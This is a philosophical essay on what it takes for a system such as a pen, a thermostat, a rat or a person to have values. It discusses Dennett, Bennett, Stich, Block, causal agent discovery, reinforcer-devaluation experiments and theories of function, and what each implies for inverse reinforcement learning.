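We start by assuming that the thing believes every truth that is relevant to its interests and that its experience has made available to it. If we attribute a false belief to it, we have to explain how the belief arose, for example from a lie told by someone it had reason to trust. We assume that it wants survival, food, comfort and other things that need no justification, and then add whatever it believes to be the best means of getting them. We also assume at first that it is perfectly rational, and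 lower that estimate when its behaviour is inconsistent with it.

In one of Dennett's examples, a mouse can see a cat waiting at a mousehole on the left and cheese at another on the right. It ought to believe that both are there, and it ought to want to eat and to avoid danger, so it will go right. We can predict this without having studied this mouse or any other mouse in a maze.

An IRL analyst watches first and then looks for a reward function that fits, whereas someone following Dennett decides what the mouse wants before it moves, and its behaviour can then prove her wrong. If she relied only on behaviour, her reasoning would be circular. A man's standing under a tree is evidence that he believes it is raining only if he wants to stay dry, and it is evidence that he wants to stay dry only if he believes the tree will shelter him. Dennett accepted this circularity but thought that something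 outside it constrains the attributions. For living things, he relied on their survival needs and on natural selection having designed them well. The pen has no needs, so the IRL analyst has only the film to work from.

### Why the lectern has no beliefs

Dennett tested his definition on the lectern in the room where he was lecturing. We could suppose the lectern believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to remain there. A rational agent with that belief and desire would stay put, as the lectern does. The intentional stance therefore predicts the lectern's behaviour perfectly, and if that makes the lectern a believer, then everything is a believer.

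He answered that the intentional stance does not help us predict what the lectern will do. We already knew that it would do nothing, and we made up a belief and a desire to fit. But for people, animals and many computers, the stance is often the only practical way to predict what they will do.

Crediting the pen on the desk with a desire to stay there fails for the same reason. We already knew that the pen would lie there, and we inferred the desire from that. If someone tilts the desk and the pen rolls off, we can say instead that it really wanted to be lower down, but then we are inferring the desire from what we know about slopes. An object like a lectern could still qualify for a goal. If it returned to the middle of the room whenever the cleaners moved it, and went around the chairs to get there, crediting it with a goal would help us predict what it would do the next day.

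### From the pen to the person

The thermostat is a slightly better candidate for having values than the pen, though Dennett called it about as degenerate a case as could hold our attention. Describing what it wants helps people who don't know how it works, but an engineer doesn't need to. Dennett jokingly allowed it half a dozen beliefs, but argued that they had little content. McCarthy had credited a thermostat with the belief that the room is too cold. Dennett objected that it has no concept of heat, since the same mechanism attached to other equipment could control the water in a tank or the speed of a train, so it can believe only that something is too high or too low.

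Dennett then imagined giving the thermostat an eye that can recognise shivering people, and enough knowledge of geography to conclude that it is probably somewhere cold if it learns that it is in Winnipeg in December. It could also choose the fuel, buy it from the cheapest reliable dealer and check the draught-proofing. Each addition makes the device harder to use for anything except keeping rooms warm, which makes it more definite what its beliefs and wants are about. He saw no point in this process at which the device starts to have real beliefs.

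The chess computer ranks higher because the intentional stance saves its opponent so much work. A typical position has many legal moves but perhaps only half a dozen reasonable ones, so a player who assumes the machine will choose a reasonable move can rule out most of the legal moves, even without knowing which one it will choose. But the machine has only one purpose, and Dennett called its rationality "pinched and artificial".

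Treating people as having beliefs and desires lets us predict their behaviour from far less information than we would otherwise need. In another of Dennett's examples, a Mrs Gardner answers the telephone, and we hear her ask whether her husband is bringing his boss home to dinner within the hour, and tell him to buy a bottle of wine on the way. We predict that a car will stop in the drive within an hour and two people will get out, one of them carrying a bottle in a paper bag. We will probably be right, even though we know nothing about the traffic or the layout of the shop.

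### The Martians who need no psychology

If things have values wherever crediting them with values helps someone to predict, then whether a thing has values seems to depend on what the predictor knows. Suppose a driver says that her car doesn't want to start, and a mechanic finds that the battery is flat. The car seems to have a desire relative to the driver but not to the mechanic, only because the driver doesn't know about the battery. Dennett invited this reading in 1971, when he wrote that a thing is an intentional system only in relation to the strategies of someone trying to predict it. Ten years later he said that he wanted to discourage it. He held that we are free to adopt the intentional stance or not, but that how well it would work if we did is an objective fact.

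The philosopher Robert Nozick had pressed the point with a story about Martians who are such good physicists that they can predict everything we do by calculating the motions of particles, including the closing figure of the Dow Jones index days in advance. They can predict us without attributing wants to us, just as an engineer can predict a thermostat. So if the engineer may say that the thermostat wants nothing, it seems that the Martians may say the same about us.

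Dennett replied that these Martians would be missing something. Suppose they watch a stockbroker order 500 shares in General Motors and predict every movement of his fingers on the telephone and every vibration of his vocal cords. He could have placed the order with countless other movements, or another broker could have placed it, and the market would have responded the same way. All these movements are ways of ordering the shares. A Martian who doesn't see this has missed a regularity that was there whether or not anyone needed it to make predictions.

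Dennett made this more exact in *Real Patterns* (1991). He printed six frames of 900 dots each, using a program that alternates ten black dots with ten white ones and then adds random errors. Listing a frame's dots one by one takes 900 bits. If there are few errors, it takes far fewer bits to send "ten black, ten white, and so on" with a list of the exceptions. In the noisiest frame, the list of exceptions is so long that this description is no shorter. Dennett proposed that a pattern is real if some description of the data is shorter than the full list of dots. By this definition, a pattern can be real even if nobody has noticed it, which answers the charge about ignorance.

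He also described a world in which any observer can predict as the Martians do. The Game of Life, invented by the mathematician John Conway, is a grid of cells that are each on or off. At each step a cell stays as it is if exactly two of its eight neighbours are on, turns on if exactly three are, and is otherwise off. Anyone who applies this rule can predict the grid's whole future without error. One could in principle build a computer out of patterns on the grid and program it to play chess. An observer who realised this could predict what the grid will do next by looking for a good chess move, instead of calculating a few trillion cells through a few hundred thousand steps. She would sometimes be wrong, since the program might play badly or stray cells might damage it. The chess player is still no less real a pattern, even though the physics of this world is completely known.

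This lets us treat the driver and the Martians differently. The Martians lose something if they stop talking about what the broker wants, but the mechanic loses nothing by not talking about what the car wants, because the flat battery explains both why it won't start and why the headlights are dim.

However, the definition alone doesn't exclude the pen. "The pen wants to stay on the desk, and does" is also much shorter than a list of a hundred identical frames, so under the definition it describes a real pattern. To exclude the pen, we have to compare that sentence with the best plain description of the same film, as with the lectern. "The pen stays on the desk" is shorter and predicts just as much.

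Dennett also accepted that two people can find different real patterns in the same data. He imagined Jones, who bets on a simple pattern and allows many errors, and Brown, who bets on a complicated one and allows few. Both may get rich, and then there may be no fact about which is right. The same could happen with two accounts of what a person wants. In 1981 he had called this possibility practically negligible for human beings, and he endorsed McCarthy's comparison with code-breaking, in which a longer text leaves less room for two unrelated decipherings. The comparison is less reassuring for IRL, because a longer record of someone's behavior does not by itself separate what she wants from how well she pursues it.

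### Bennett's unity condition

The philosopher Jonathan Bennett agreed with most of this but thought that Dennett attributed wants to too many things. Chemical explanations of an animal's movements go deeper than explanations in terms of what it wants, and they can be more precise. In *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, Bennett (1993) asked why we shouldn't then always prefer the chemical explanations. He found two answers in Dennett's writing. One is that we often don't know the chemistry. The other is that we may take whatever stance we like without justifying it, and this is what allows Dennett to attribute wants to a thermostat.

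Bennett's own answer, which he called the unity condition, was that talk of wants is legitimate only when it unites episodes that otherwise have nothing in common. Suppose that whenever a sea creature detects a certain chemical in the water, it waves its tentacles and then brings them to its mouth. One kind of stimulus produces one kind of movement, and that covers all the facts, so it isn't legitimate to say that the creature wants food. Another animal might get its food in many ways, in response to many different sights and smells. Its movements share only a tendency to bring it food, and the situations share only that it could do something in each of them to get food. (Since animals make mistakes, Bennett also included situations that merely resemble these from the animal's point of view.) No account of the animal's chemistry is likely to group just these episodes together, so it is legitimate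 to say that this animal wants food.

The thermostat fails the condition, because "it closes a switch when the temperature drops" describes everything it does. The retractable pen fails it too. Bennett required a goal to unite the different things that a single animal or machine does, so a thermostat doesn't meet the condition just because one goal covers many thermostats with different mechanisms.

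The condition also helps us decide which goal to attribute. Suppose a monkey gives a warning cry and its companions climb a tree. The monkey may have wanted them to climb, or to think a leopard was nearby. If its cries on other occasions lead them to do different things that all make sense when a leopard is nearby, only the second goal explains every case. An IRL analyst faces the same choice whenever a narrow reward function and a broader one both fit the behavior she has recorded.

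Dennett's texts contain most of a reply. He thought we could never finish sorting the things that really have beliefs from those it is merely useful to treat that way, and that it was better to study how simple cases develop into complicated ones. His improved thermostat, which has several ways of detecting that people are cold and several ways of responding, would meet Bennett's condition. Bennett accepted that the matter is one of degree, but said a thing can still fall off the bottom of the scale. He also quoted Dennett as conceding that a very simple mechanical explanation, once confirmed, counts against the account in terms of beliefs. Their disagreement hardly matters for the pen, since neither would credit it with values. It does matter for the thermostat, where Bennett seems to have the stronger argument. Dennett disqualified the lectern because we learn nothing new by attributing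 beliefs and desires to it, and anyone who knows where a thermostat's switch opens and closes learns nothing new by attributing desires to the thermostat.

### Agents that make mistakes

Dennett's procedure begins by assuming a perfectly rational agent, but people are not perfectly rational. Stich (2011), in *Dennett on Intentional Systems*, gives the example of a boy at a lemonade stand who gives two cents too little change. We suppose that he isn't yet very good at sums. If we assumed that he was rational, we would have to suppose instead that he thinks a quarter is worth 23 cents, or that he is a cheat. Similarly, an astronaut sends his craft into a spin because he forgot to allow for an asteroid that he could see through the window. Desires raise the same problem. A man who collects spiders, and doesn't even find them pretty, spends his holiday in the Nevada heat looking for one more.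 He wants the spider, though it would be odd to say that he *ought* to want it.

Stich finds two lines of defence in Dennett's work, a hard one and a soft one. On the hard line, we can no longer describe a system in terms of beliefs when it stops being rational, and we should go back to the design stance. Dennett compared making room for error in a theory of belief to adding a rule to chess that permits a certain number of illegal moves. Poor players who overlook three illegal moves in an average game are still playing by the ordinary rules, but badly. Stich answers that we can coherently say that a man has miscalculated his bank balance. He also does not think that natural selection guarantees rationality. An animal that falls ill after one meal and then avoids all similar food will have many false beliefs about food, and may well live longer because of them.

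The soft line keeps the ideal agent as a framework and corrects it with what we learn about how people go wrong. In a passage that Stich quotes, Dennett accepts that we all do this. Stich thinks this is by far the better defence, but he would drop the ideal altogether. He thinks we measure other people against ourselves, which is why familiar mistakes are easier to describe than bizarre ones.

Someone who cares about prediction loses little by taking the soft line. "He wants to give the right change but can't add" predicts the boy's behavior better than assuming he is perfectly rational, and far better than anything we know about his neurons. But we can attribute mistakes as freely as desires. If we say that a pen wants to fly but always fails, we predict that it will lie still on the desk, just as we would if we said that it wants to stay there. So the mistakes we attribute must also improve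 our predictions.

The Boltzmann model in IRL assumes that people are more likely to choose options they value more, and it treats any departure from the best option as noise. This works for small slips but not for a mistake like the astronaut's. If the safe setting is worth 10 units more to him than the one that causes the spin, and those are his only options, the model gives the spin a probability of about one in 22,000. An analyst who can't represent forgetting will therefore take the accident as evidence that the astronaut didn't much mind spinning.

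Stich gives another example that should worry anyone who thinks that prediction is all there is to having values. Dennett had admitted that it would upset our view of some "people" to learn that they were puppets remotely controlled by Martians. But we could still predict the puppets' behaviour just as well from the intentional stance. A defender could answer that the wants are real but belong to the Martians, as the letter-writer's wants belong to her and not to her pen. That seems right, but it requires us to find out where the control comes from, and we may not be able to learn that from the puppets' behaviour.

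### What the view asks of inverse reinforcement learning

On this view, an IRL analyst may say that a system values what a reward function rewards only when that function predicts the system's behavior better than a mechanical description does. She has to test the function on situations that she did not use to find it, because IRL chooses the function to fit her record, much as we chose the lectern's desires to fit its behavior.

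A preference for staying put predicts the pen's behavior no better than the odds that it stays put, and it does worse once someone tilts the desk, so the analyst should report no reward function for the pen. The driver's reward function is worth reporting if it predicts how the driver treats pedestrians on roads that weren't in the data.

"Better" can't simply mean "more accurate", because the Martians' physics would always be at least as accurate as a reward function, so nobody would count as having values. The analyst has to weigh accuracy against the length of the description and the work of using it. Jones and Brown made this trade-off in different ways, and formal tests are meant to quantify it. She also has to compare the reward function with the best mechanical description she can find, because almost any goal will look useful beside a poor mechanical description. For a thermostat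 set to 20 degrees, "It turns the heat on at 19 degrees and off at 21" is short and covers everything the thermostat will do. By this standard she should not report a reward function for the thermostat either, even though Dennett was content to keep calling it an intentional system.

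## The view that values need planning or adaptation inside the system

Dennett's standard treats two systems alike if attributing the same wants to them predicts their behavior equally well. People who hold the third view think this leaves out what matters most. For them, a system has values only if something inside it chooses actions because of their likely results, and would choose differently if those results were different.

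### Block's lookup-table machine

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block gave the best-known argument that a system's inner workings matter. He was writing about intelligence, and his target was the Turing test. In this test, a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine, and the machine passes if the judge can't tell which is which. Judges can be gullible, so Block first strengthened his opponents' view to say that a system is intelligent if it has the capacity to reply sensibly to any series of remarks. He then described a machine that has this capacity but, he thought, no intelligence.

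English has a finite number of words, so a judge and a machine can type only a finite number of different conversations in an hour. A huge team of programmers lists every conversation in which the machine's replies make sense, perhaps by working out what Block's Aunt Bertha would say, and stores the list in the machine. When the judge types sentence A, the machine finds all the conversations that begin with A, picks one at random and types its second sentence, B. When the judge answers with C, the machine picks its next reply in the same way from the conversations that begin with A, B and C. It can continue like this for the whole hour without a senseless reply. Block concluded that the machine "has the intelligence of a toaster", and that any intelligence it exhibits belongs to the programmers.

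The argument also applies to wants. Suppose the judge asks what the machine would like for lunch, and it types "soup". Told that there is no soup, it types "a sandwich, then". The machine produces both replies by matching strings of letters, without comparing soup with sandwiches. An IRL analyst with many such transcripts would still infer a preference for soup over sandwiches, and her reward function would predict the next transcript very well. But that preference is Aunt Bertha's, or what the programmers imagined hers to be.

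Block rejected the objection that, by this reasoning, no machine could have intelligence or wants of its own because people build every machine. If engineers gave a machine general methods for learning and solving problems, its intelligence would be its own, just as a person's is her own even if her parents did a great deal to produce it. The lookup-table machine is different because a programmer thought of each reply. If it makes a clever pun, the programmers can say which colleague came up with it. Block compared the machine to a man who plays chess against two grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other.

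Nobody could build Block's machine. If the judge had only a thousand possible remarks at each turn and took thirty turns, the list would need 10⁹⁰ conversations, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. This doesn't weaken Block's argument, which requires only that something could possibly behave intelligently without being intelligent. But it limits the lesson for IRL, because a real system that replies sensibly to anything must use a more compact method than looking up answers. Its behaviour can therefore still be good evidence of what is happening inside.

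### Algorithms with a place for a goal

If the mechanism matters, we need to know what to look for in it. People who work on value learning, the attempt to teach machines what humans want, sometimes distinguish between what a system does (its output), what it is (the algorithm that produces the output) and what it wants. What it wants is an interpretation, which someone makes by looking at the output, and perhaps the algorithm, and writing down a reward function to match.

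The interpretation is easy to overlook when an algorithm stores its goal in a separate variable, as in alg(u), where u is the goal. A chess program, for example, might have one setting for "win" and another for "lose as quickly as possible". It would use the same search for either goal, and an engineer could read or change the setting. IRL models often describe people this way. In cooperative IRL, the person's goal is a quantity θ that she knows and the robot does not, so the model assumes from the start that there is a fact about what she wants for the robot to discover.

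Other algorithms have no variable of this kind. To find a goal in one of them, an analyst has to invent a one-variable algorithm and a goal that together reproduce the original, and she can usually do this in several ways. The pen's only rule is "stay". She can reproduce this behavior with a system that does whatever its reward function ranks highest and a reward for staying, with a system that does whatever its reward function ranks lowest and a reward for rolling, or with a system that stays regardless of its reward function.

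No part of the pen gives us a reason to prefer one of these descriptions, because no part sets a target the way a thermostat's dial sets a temperature. Replacing a round barrel with a hexagonal one makes the pen less likely to roll, but it doesn't redirect any effort, because the pen wasn't making any. The ink, the spring and the refill don't set a target either.

Nobody has found a single variable in the human brain that holds a person's goal. If values required one, we might have to conclude that people, like pens, have no values, even though the view is meant to distinguish the two. A more promising approach is to look for a goal's effects on behavior. Someone who acts to bring about a result will change what she does when she learns that it no longer brings that result, and we can check this without knowing where in her brain the goal is.

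### A causal test for agents

Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) made this idea precise in *Discovering Agents*. Roughly, they count a system as an agent if it would act differently if its actions had different effects. A firm that sets a price to maximise profit is an agent by this definition, because it would change the price if it learned that its customers had become more price-sensitive. A rock that happens to be the perfect size to block a pipe is in the optimal position to stop the water, but it is not an agent, because it would not adapt if the pipe were wider.

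The main example is a mouse on the middle square of a row of three. It chooses to go left or right, but because of ice it ends up on the side it chose only 75 per cent of the time. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and otherwise on the left. If the mouse heads right, its chance of getting the cheese is 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70, and if it heads left, the chance is 0.30, so it should head right. If we change the probability that the cheese is on the right to 0.1, the two chances swap, and a mouse that knows this will head left. It should also head left if the cheese is still on the right with probability 0.9 but the ice gets so bad that the mouse slips to the wrong side 75 per cent of the time.

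In a causal graph, an arrow from one variable to another means that changing the first can change the second. The mouse's graph is D → X → U, where D is its decision, X is its position and U is whether it gets the cheese. Kenton and colleagues add a mechanism variable for each of the three, which fixes how that variable depends on the ones before it. The mechanism of X is the chance of slipping, the mechanism of U is the chance that the cheese is on the right, and the mechanism of D is the mouse's rule for deciding. Changing either chance changes the rule, so arrows run from the mechanisms of X and U to the mechanism of D. These arrows point backwards in time, from what happens after the decision to the rule behind it. In causal models of physical systems, mechanisms usually don't affect one another.

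The method also distinguishes what the mouse wants for its own sake from what it wants as a means. If we cut the link between position and cheese, so that the mouse's chance of cheese is the same wherever it stands, it stops adjusting to the ice. This shows that it cared about its position only as a way of getting cheese. It still adjusts to changes in the cheese itself, although getting the cheese leads to nothing further in the model. An arrow marks something the agent values in itself if it survives this check and the agent stops adjusting altogether when we cut the effects of its decision.

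The second check is important for the pen. The variables are whether the pen rolls, where it ends up and what happens to it there. We can change what happens to a pen that falls by replacing the carpet with a bucket of water. A mouse can learn about a change like this without being told, but it may need many rounds under the new conditions, so we test the pen over many rounds too. We leave it on the desk above the bucket for a thousand afternoons, and it rolls as often as it did before.

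Tilting the desk changes where a rolling pen will go, and the pen responds, but its response doesn't depend on where rolling will take it. If someone caught the pen and put it back every time it moved, so that rolling no longer affected where it ended up, the pen would still roll whenever the desk tilted. The procedure therefore identifies no decision, goal or agent, a result that IRL cannot return. The procedure gives the same result in an example from Kenton and colleagues in which one variable causes a second and the second causes a third.

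For the thermostat, they imagine altering the heater so that it cools the room. An existing thermostat would still switch the heater on when the room is cold, making the room colder, so the thermostat is not an agent. A person in the same room would usually adapt once someone told her about the change. We can change the consequences of her actions in countless other ways, and she will respond to many of them, though she may be slow or make mistakes at first.

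Kenton and colleagues prove that their procedure recovers the right graph. Among other things, the proof assumes that agents respond optimally to every change, which people do not. It also assumes that only decisions have mechanisms that respond to later consequences in the way just described. This second assumption is close to the claim that only agents adapt, so the theorem can't be an argument for that claim. Support for the definition has to come from examples like the rock and the firm, which I find convincing within their limits.

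### Whether the designer is part of the system

Kenton and colleagues accept that the thermostat together with its creation process is an agent, although the thermostat alone is not. If the designers had known that the heater would cool the room, they would probably have wired the thermostat the other way round. Kenton and colleagues treat reinforcement learning programs in the same way. The training process adapts to the environment, but the frozen policy it produces generally does not. They think that simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from the process that creates them, and that anyone looking for goal-directed behaviour often has to include this process.

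That is reasonable if the aim is to explain why the thermostat is so well suited to heating rooms. It is less helpful for finding out what the thermostat values, because by the same reasoning a pen together with its factory is an agent. If customers began to write on plastic, the manufacturer would change the ink. People also have a creation process, natural selection, which would have given us different reflexes if blinking had injured our ancestors' eyes. A blink would therefore count as part of an agent's behaviour, even in someone trying not to blink. It seems better to attribute the values to whatever does the adapting, which for the thermostat is its designers. Whether their purposes also belong to the thermostat in some derived sense is a separate question.

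The same answer deals with Block's machine, which would otherwise be a problem for the causal test. If the judge types that the soup contains peanuts and that Aunt Bertha is allergic to them, the machine changes its order, but only because a programmer foresaw the remark and worked out what Aunt Bertha would say.

The modeller still has some freedom in where to draw the boundary. Kenton and colleagues point out that their labels depend on which variables she includes. If she leaves out a real decision but includes its effects, the procedure will label those effects as decisions. For example, she might model a pen that is writing a letter but leave out the hand. If we replace the paper with a waxy kind that takes ink only under pressure, the pen presses harder, so the procedure labels it an agent that wants its words to be legible. An experimenter can correct this mistake by taking the pen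 out of the hand and trying again, but she has to suspect that something is missing, and the procedure does not identify what it is.

### Rats that stop pressing the lever

Psychologists had been running a similar test on animals for four decades before Kenton and colleagues wrote their definition. In early experiments reported in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation* (1981), Adams and Dickinson trained hungry rats to press a lever for sucrose pellets. They then made the pellets unattractive by letting the rats eat some and injecting them with lithium chloride, which causes nausea. After several such pairings, the rats ate fewer pellets than a comparison group that had received the pellets and the illness at separate times.

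The experimenters then put the rats back with the lever, which now delivered nothing, so that the rats could not learn anything new during the test. No rat has ever pressed the lever and received a pellet that it found disgusting. If a rat presses less than before, it must have combined two things it learned separately, that the lever brings pellets and that the pellets are now bad. If the sight of the lever alone triggered pressing, the illness should make no difference.

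After moderate training, rats do press less for the devalued food, but after extensive training they keep pressing, as de Wit, Kindt and colleagues (2018) explain in *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits*. Psychologists call pressing goal-directed if it drops when the food is devalued, and a habit if it continues. The two groups consist of different rats but differ only in how long they trained, so a rat that trains for long enough presumably shifts from goal-directed to habitual control while its movements look much the same. However, *Expected Value of Control and the Motivational Control of Habitual Action* notes that in many studies actions did not become habitual even after extensive training.

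The evidence from people is more confusing. De Wit and colleagues tried five times to produce habits by long practice and failed each time. In one experiment, 74 Cambridge students learned to respond to signals by pressing a foot pedal to prevent a mildly unpleasant shock to the left or right wrist. One group had two practice trials with each signal and the other 33. The experimenters then disconnected the electrodes on one wrist and told the students it was safe. A student acting out of habit should keep pressing the pedal for the safe wrist. The researchers expected more of this in the group with more practice but did not find it. At the time, only one published experiment, with 31 participants, had found that longer training made people less sensitive to a change in the value of a reward.

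*The evaluation of devaluation* (Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues, 2026) followed up that experiment, which had used snacks and let people eat one of them until they were sick of it. Other researchers had repeated it, found that many people kept responding for the unwanted snack after a single day of training, and concluded that habits can form very quickly. Vázquez-Millán and colleagues suspected that these people still wanted the snack, perhaps to eat later, so they used money instead. Participants learned which keys earned money in response to which images, and then one of the outcomes became a loss. Of 123 students, 107 passed a check that they had learned the associations, 55 after one day of training and 52 after three. Most people in both groups behaved in a goal-directed way, and those who seemed habitual were more likely to have misunderstood the instructions about the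 loss. The length of training made no detectable difference, but the study was only large enough to detect a medium-sized effect, so there could still be a small one.

People still have habits. Vázquez-Millán and colleagues also describe experiments in which people gave the old, habitual response when they had to react very quickly, but the same people responded correctly to the new situation when they had more time. These experiments are more direct evidence than the rat studies that one creature can have both kinds of control.

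Devaluation changes what a result is worth, whereas the definition in *Discovering Agents* concerns what an action brings about. Psychologists have a test for that too, in which a response that used to produce a reward now prevents it. This is probably the closest laboratory equivalent of rewiring the heater. But in *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans*, Molinero, Martínez-López and colleagues (2025) had no more success detecting habits in people with it than others had with devaluation.

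### Reflexes and habits in inverse reinforcement learning

If an analyst applies IRL to the overtrained rat, she will get its preferences wrong. Suppose the rat presses the lever in 90 of 100 moments after the pellets have made it ill. Under the Boltzmann model, it values pressing more than not pressing by the logarithm of 9, or about 2.2. Yet it leaves the pellets alone if she puts a dish of them in its cage, so a liking for pellets doesn't explain the pressing. The model cannot represent an action that continues after its reason has gone, so it wrongly attributes the pressing to a current preference.

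The same thing happens with people. If a woman drives towards her old office on the first morning of a new job, the analyst concludes that she would rather be at the old one. If she blinks at a puff of air from an optician's machine, the analyst concludes that she doesn't want the eye test. As with the astronaut, adding noise to the model doesn't help. Habits and reflexes occur reliably in the same circumstances, so more data would make the analyst more confident of the wrong answer.

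On the third view, the analyst should change the consequences of behaviour before she counts it as evidence of what someone wants. If we offer the woman a large sum not to blink and she blinks anyway, the blink isn't evidence of what she wants. The drive to the office is less clear. She will correct it as soon as she notices, but the habit probably formed because she once had a good reason to go there, so it may be decent evidence of what she wanted last year. Given the failed experiments with people, the analyst also shouldn't assume that a frequent action is a habit. It would be safer to give more weight to choices that people had time to think about.

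### Values in the way people divide up their options

On the view described so far, a person's values show up in how she chooses among options. Some philosophers think part of what she values is already present in how she divides the options up. Imagine a woman who grew up in a religious Jewish household and is now an atheist. She no longer thinks it matters whether she mixes meat and dairy. Yet when she plans lunch, the first question that occurs to her is "meat or dairy?", and she ends up with a different lunch than if it had been "spicy or not?"

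In reinforcement learning terms, her old religion survives in her state space, the set of distinctions she uses to represent her situation and options. A designer who builds a robot to get out of hedge mazes will choose its state space to suit its reward function, so we learn nothing more about the robot's goal from the state space than from the reward function. People's distinctions have other origins. For example, French speakers tend to use a new verb when a moving thing changes direction, and German speakers often don't. When psychologists asked both groups to watch videos and press a key whenever a new event began, the French speakers were more likely to press at a change of direction. We can't derive such distinctions from what a person currently finds rewarding, but they still affect what she does. According to this argument, they are therefore part of what it is for her to value things,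 which makes the woman who plans lunch ambivalent.

I am not sure that she is. Her question could be a habit of thought, and the usual test would be whether she drops it when it starts to work against her. But the argument does identify a real gap in IRL. The analyst supplies the list of states and actions, so if some of a person's values lie in how that person would draw up the list, the method leaves them out from the start. The pen has no list of its own to leave out, and the analyst supplied the options "stay or roll".

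### Goals that people read into their own past

*Do humans derive values from fictitious imputed coherence?* proposes that people adopt the goals they read into their own past behaviour. If so, behaviour that had no goal behind it can give rise to one. The essay describes this as a kind of IRL that people perform on themselves, starting from built-in reflexes and interests that give their behaviour a direction.

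For example, people who agree to put a small sign in their front garden are much more likely to agree later to a large, ugly one with a similar message. Perhaps they look back at the small sign and conclude that they must care about the cause. Infants take a special interest in snakes but are not clearly afraid of them, whereas many adults are. The essay suggests that a child may notice her own interest, decide that snakes must be important to her, and guess that they are dangerous.

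The essay acknowledges that this evidence is weak. The child could also have concluded that snakes are good to eat, and the hypothesis doesn't predict which interpretation people will pick. Doing someone a small favour also sometimes makes people less willing to do more, because they feel they have done enough. The essay suggests one way to distinguish the hypothesis from the rival idea that people only pretend to have values to impress others. Someone who has adopted a goal should be much more likely to keep pursuing it when nobody is watching than someone who is pretending.

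If the hypothesis is even partly right, IRL can infer a value that a person didn't have when he acted but does have a year later. The householder may have put up the small sign because the neighbour who asked was pleasant. In that case, an analyst who infers a commitment to road safety is wrong about him at the time. But if the householder draws the same inference about himself, he will have the commitment from then on. He will then pass the test that his original behaviour failed, because he will look for other ways to promote road safety if he learns that signs don't work. Telling a pen that it wants to stay on the desk has no such effect, because the pen keeps no record of what it has done, and no conclusion about its past could affect what it does next.

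### How much machinery is enough

The third view can seem arbitrary. It excludes the pen and the thermostat and includes people, but it is hard to say how complicated a mechanism has to be before it counts. Whoever draws the line may just be favouring things that resemble us. Bennett's unity condition, which requires a goal behind many different episodes, similarly leaves unclear how many episodes are enough.

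Block considered the charge of favouritism. He imagined Martians who trade with us, write for our journals and behave just as we do, although psychologists discover that their minds process information quite differently. He thought it would be crude chauvinism to deny that they were intelligent. His argument requires only that at least one kind of processing, the lookup table's, does not produce intelligence, and it leaves open how many other kinds do. When pressed on what the table lacks, he said it was a certain richness, which might have to do with applying general principles of learning and problem solving, and admitted that he wished he could say more. He thought he didn't need to, since we can reject a definition of life that implies paper clips are alive before we have a better one.

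That is fair as a defence of a counterexample, but it isn't enough for someone deciding which systems to apply IRL to. The causal test helps, because we can ask how many changes in consequences a system would adapt to. A pen or an ordinary thermostat would adapt to none, a rat to some, and a person to a great many.

Simple systems that adapt are awkward cases for this view. We could add a few lines of code to a thermostat so that it swaps its "on" and "off" signals whenever the room has been getting further from the chosen temperature for ten minutes. It would then work even with a heater that cools, so by the definition in *Discovering Agents* it would apparently be an agent. The fact that it only follows a fixed rule for when to swap may not disqualify it, since we might say that a person follows a fixed rule too if we described her in enough detail.

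Someone who holds the third view can accept that this thermostat has a very thin kind of value, or can require planning as well as adaptation. Planning differs from adaptation: the improved thermostat changes nothing until it has made the room worse, whereas the moderately trained rats pressed less before any press had brought them a pellet they disliked. I think requiring both is closer to what most people mean by wanting something, but I don't see a decisive argument for it. The choice affects what we should say about clever thermostats, and perhaps about some insects, but not about the pen, which doesn't even adapt.

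## The view that a pen's purpose belongs to its makers and users

On the fourth view, a pen's purpose is derived, meaning that the pen has it only because people make and use pens to write with. A pen, unlike a pebble, is for writing, but it doesn't want to write. When a pen runs dry in the middle of a letter, the woman writing it shakes the pen, tries it on a scrap of paper and then picks up another. She does all the adapting, and the goal of finishing the letter is hers.

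Someone who holds this view can agree with the third view that the pen has no values of its own. But she also thinks the pen can fail to meet a standard, and that IRL can't discover this standard by watching the pen.

### A pen that leaks

Suppose a pen leaks into its owner's pocket. An analyst models the pen as having two actions, leaking and holding its ink, and observes it leaking in 95 of 100 frames. The Boltzmann model then assigns leaking a higher value than holding ink, by the natural logarithm of 19, or about 2.9. The owner, however, says the pen is broken. The model allows for mistakes, but with two actions it always treats the rarer one as the mistake, which here is holding the ink.

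We can't call the pen broken without knowing what it is supposed to do, and the film doesn't show that. In 1973 the philosopher Larry Wright proposed that a thing's function is whichever of its effects explains why the thing is there. A heart pumps blood and makes a thumping noise, but animals have hearts because hearts pump, so pumping is the function. Pens write, roll off tables and mark people's places in books, but shops stock them because they write. A pen lies on a desk more reliably than it does anything else, but that isn't why there are pens. Godfrey-Smith (1993), in *Functions*, credited Wright's article with reorienting the debate. He thought much of the work of the next twenty years had refined Wright's idea, even when the people doing it resisted that description.

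Ruth Millikan insisted in *In Defense of Proper Functions* (1989) that her account did not overlap with Wright's at all. They differ over cases like a pen that can't write because its barrel is cracked. This pen can't be there because it writes, though we might say that it is there because pens in general write. Wright, discussing the organs of the body, held that such a statement is about what things of that kind do now and doesn't reduce to what they did in the past. Millikan objected that he never explains how one fact about the present could cause another.

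Her own definition looks to history. Roughly, a thing has F as a proper function in either of two cases:

- It is a copy of earlier things that actually did F, and it exists partly because they did.
- It is the product of something that itself has the function of getting F done, and that normally does so by producing things like this one. Millikan calls this a derived proper function.

The cracked pen meets the first condition. The factory copied it from earlier pens, and kept making the model because those pens wrote and people bought them. The crack doesn't change this history, so the pen is still for writing and is failing at it, though this doesn't yet show that it is badly off. The second condition covers a pen with a completely new design that has never worked. Millikan holds that intentions have proper functions that match their contents, so the prototype gets its function from what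 its designer meant it to do. She recalls Christopher Robin saying that a train brake he made is very good but hasn't worked yet. She points out that he can properly call it a brake, and that the joke is in his calling it a very good one.

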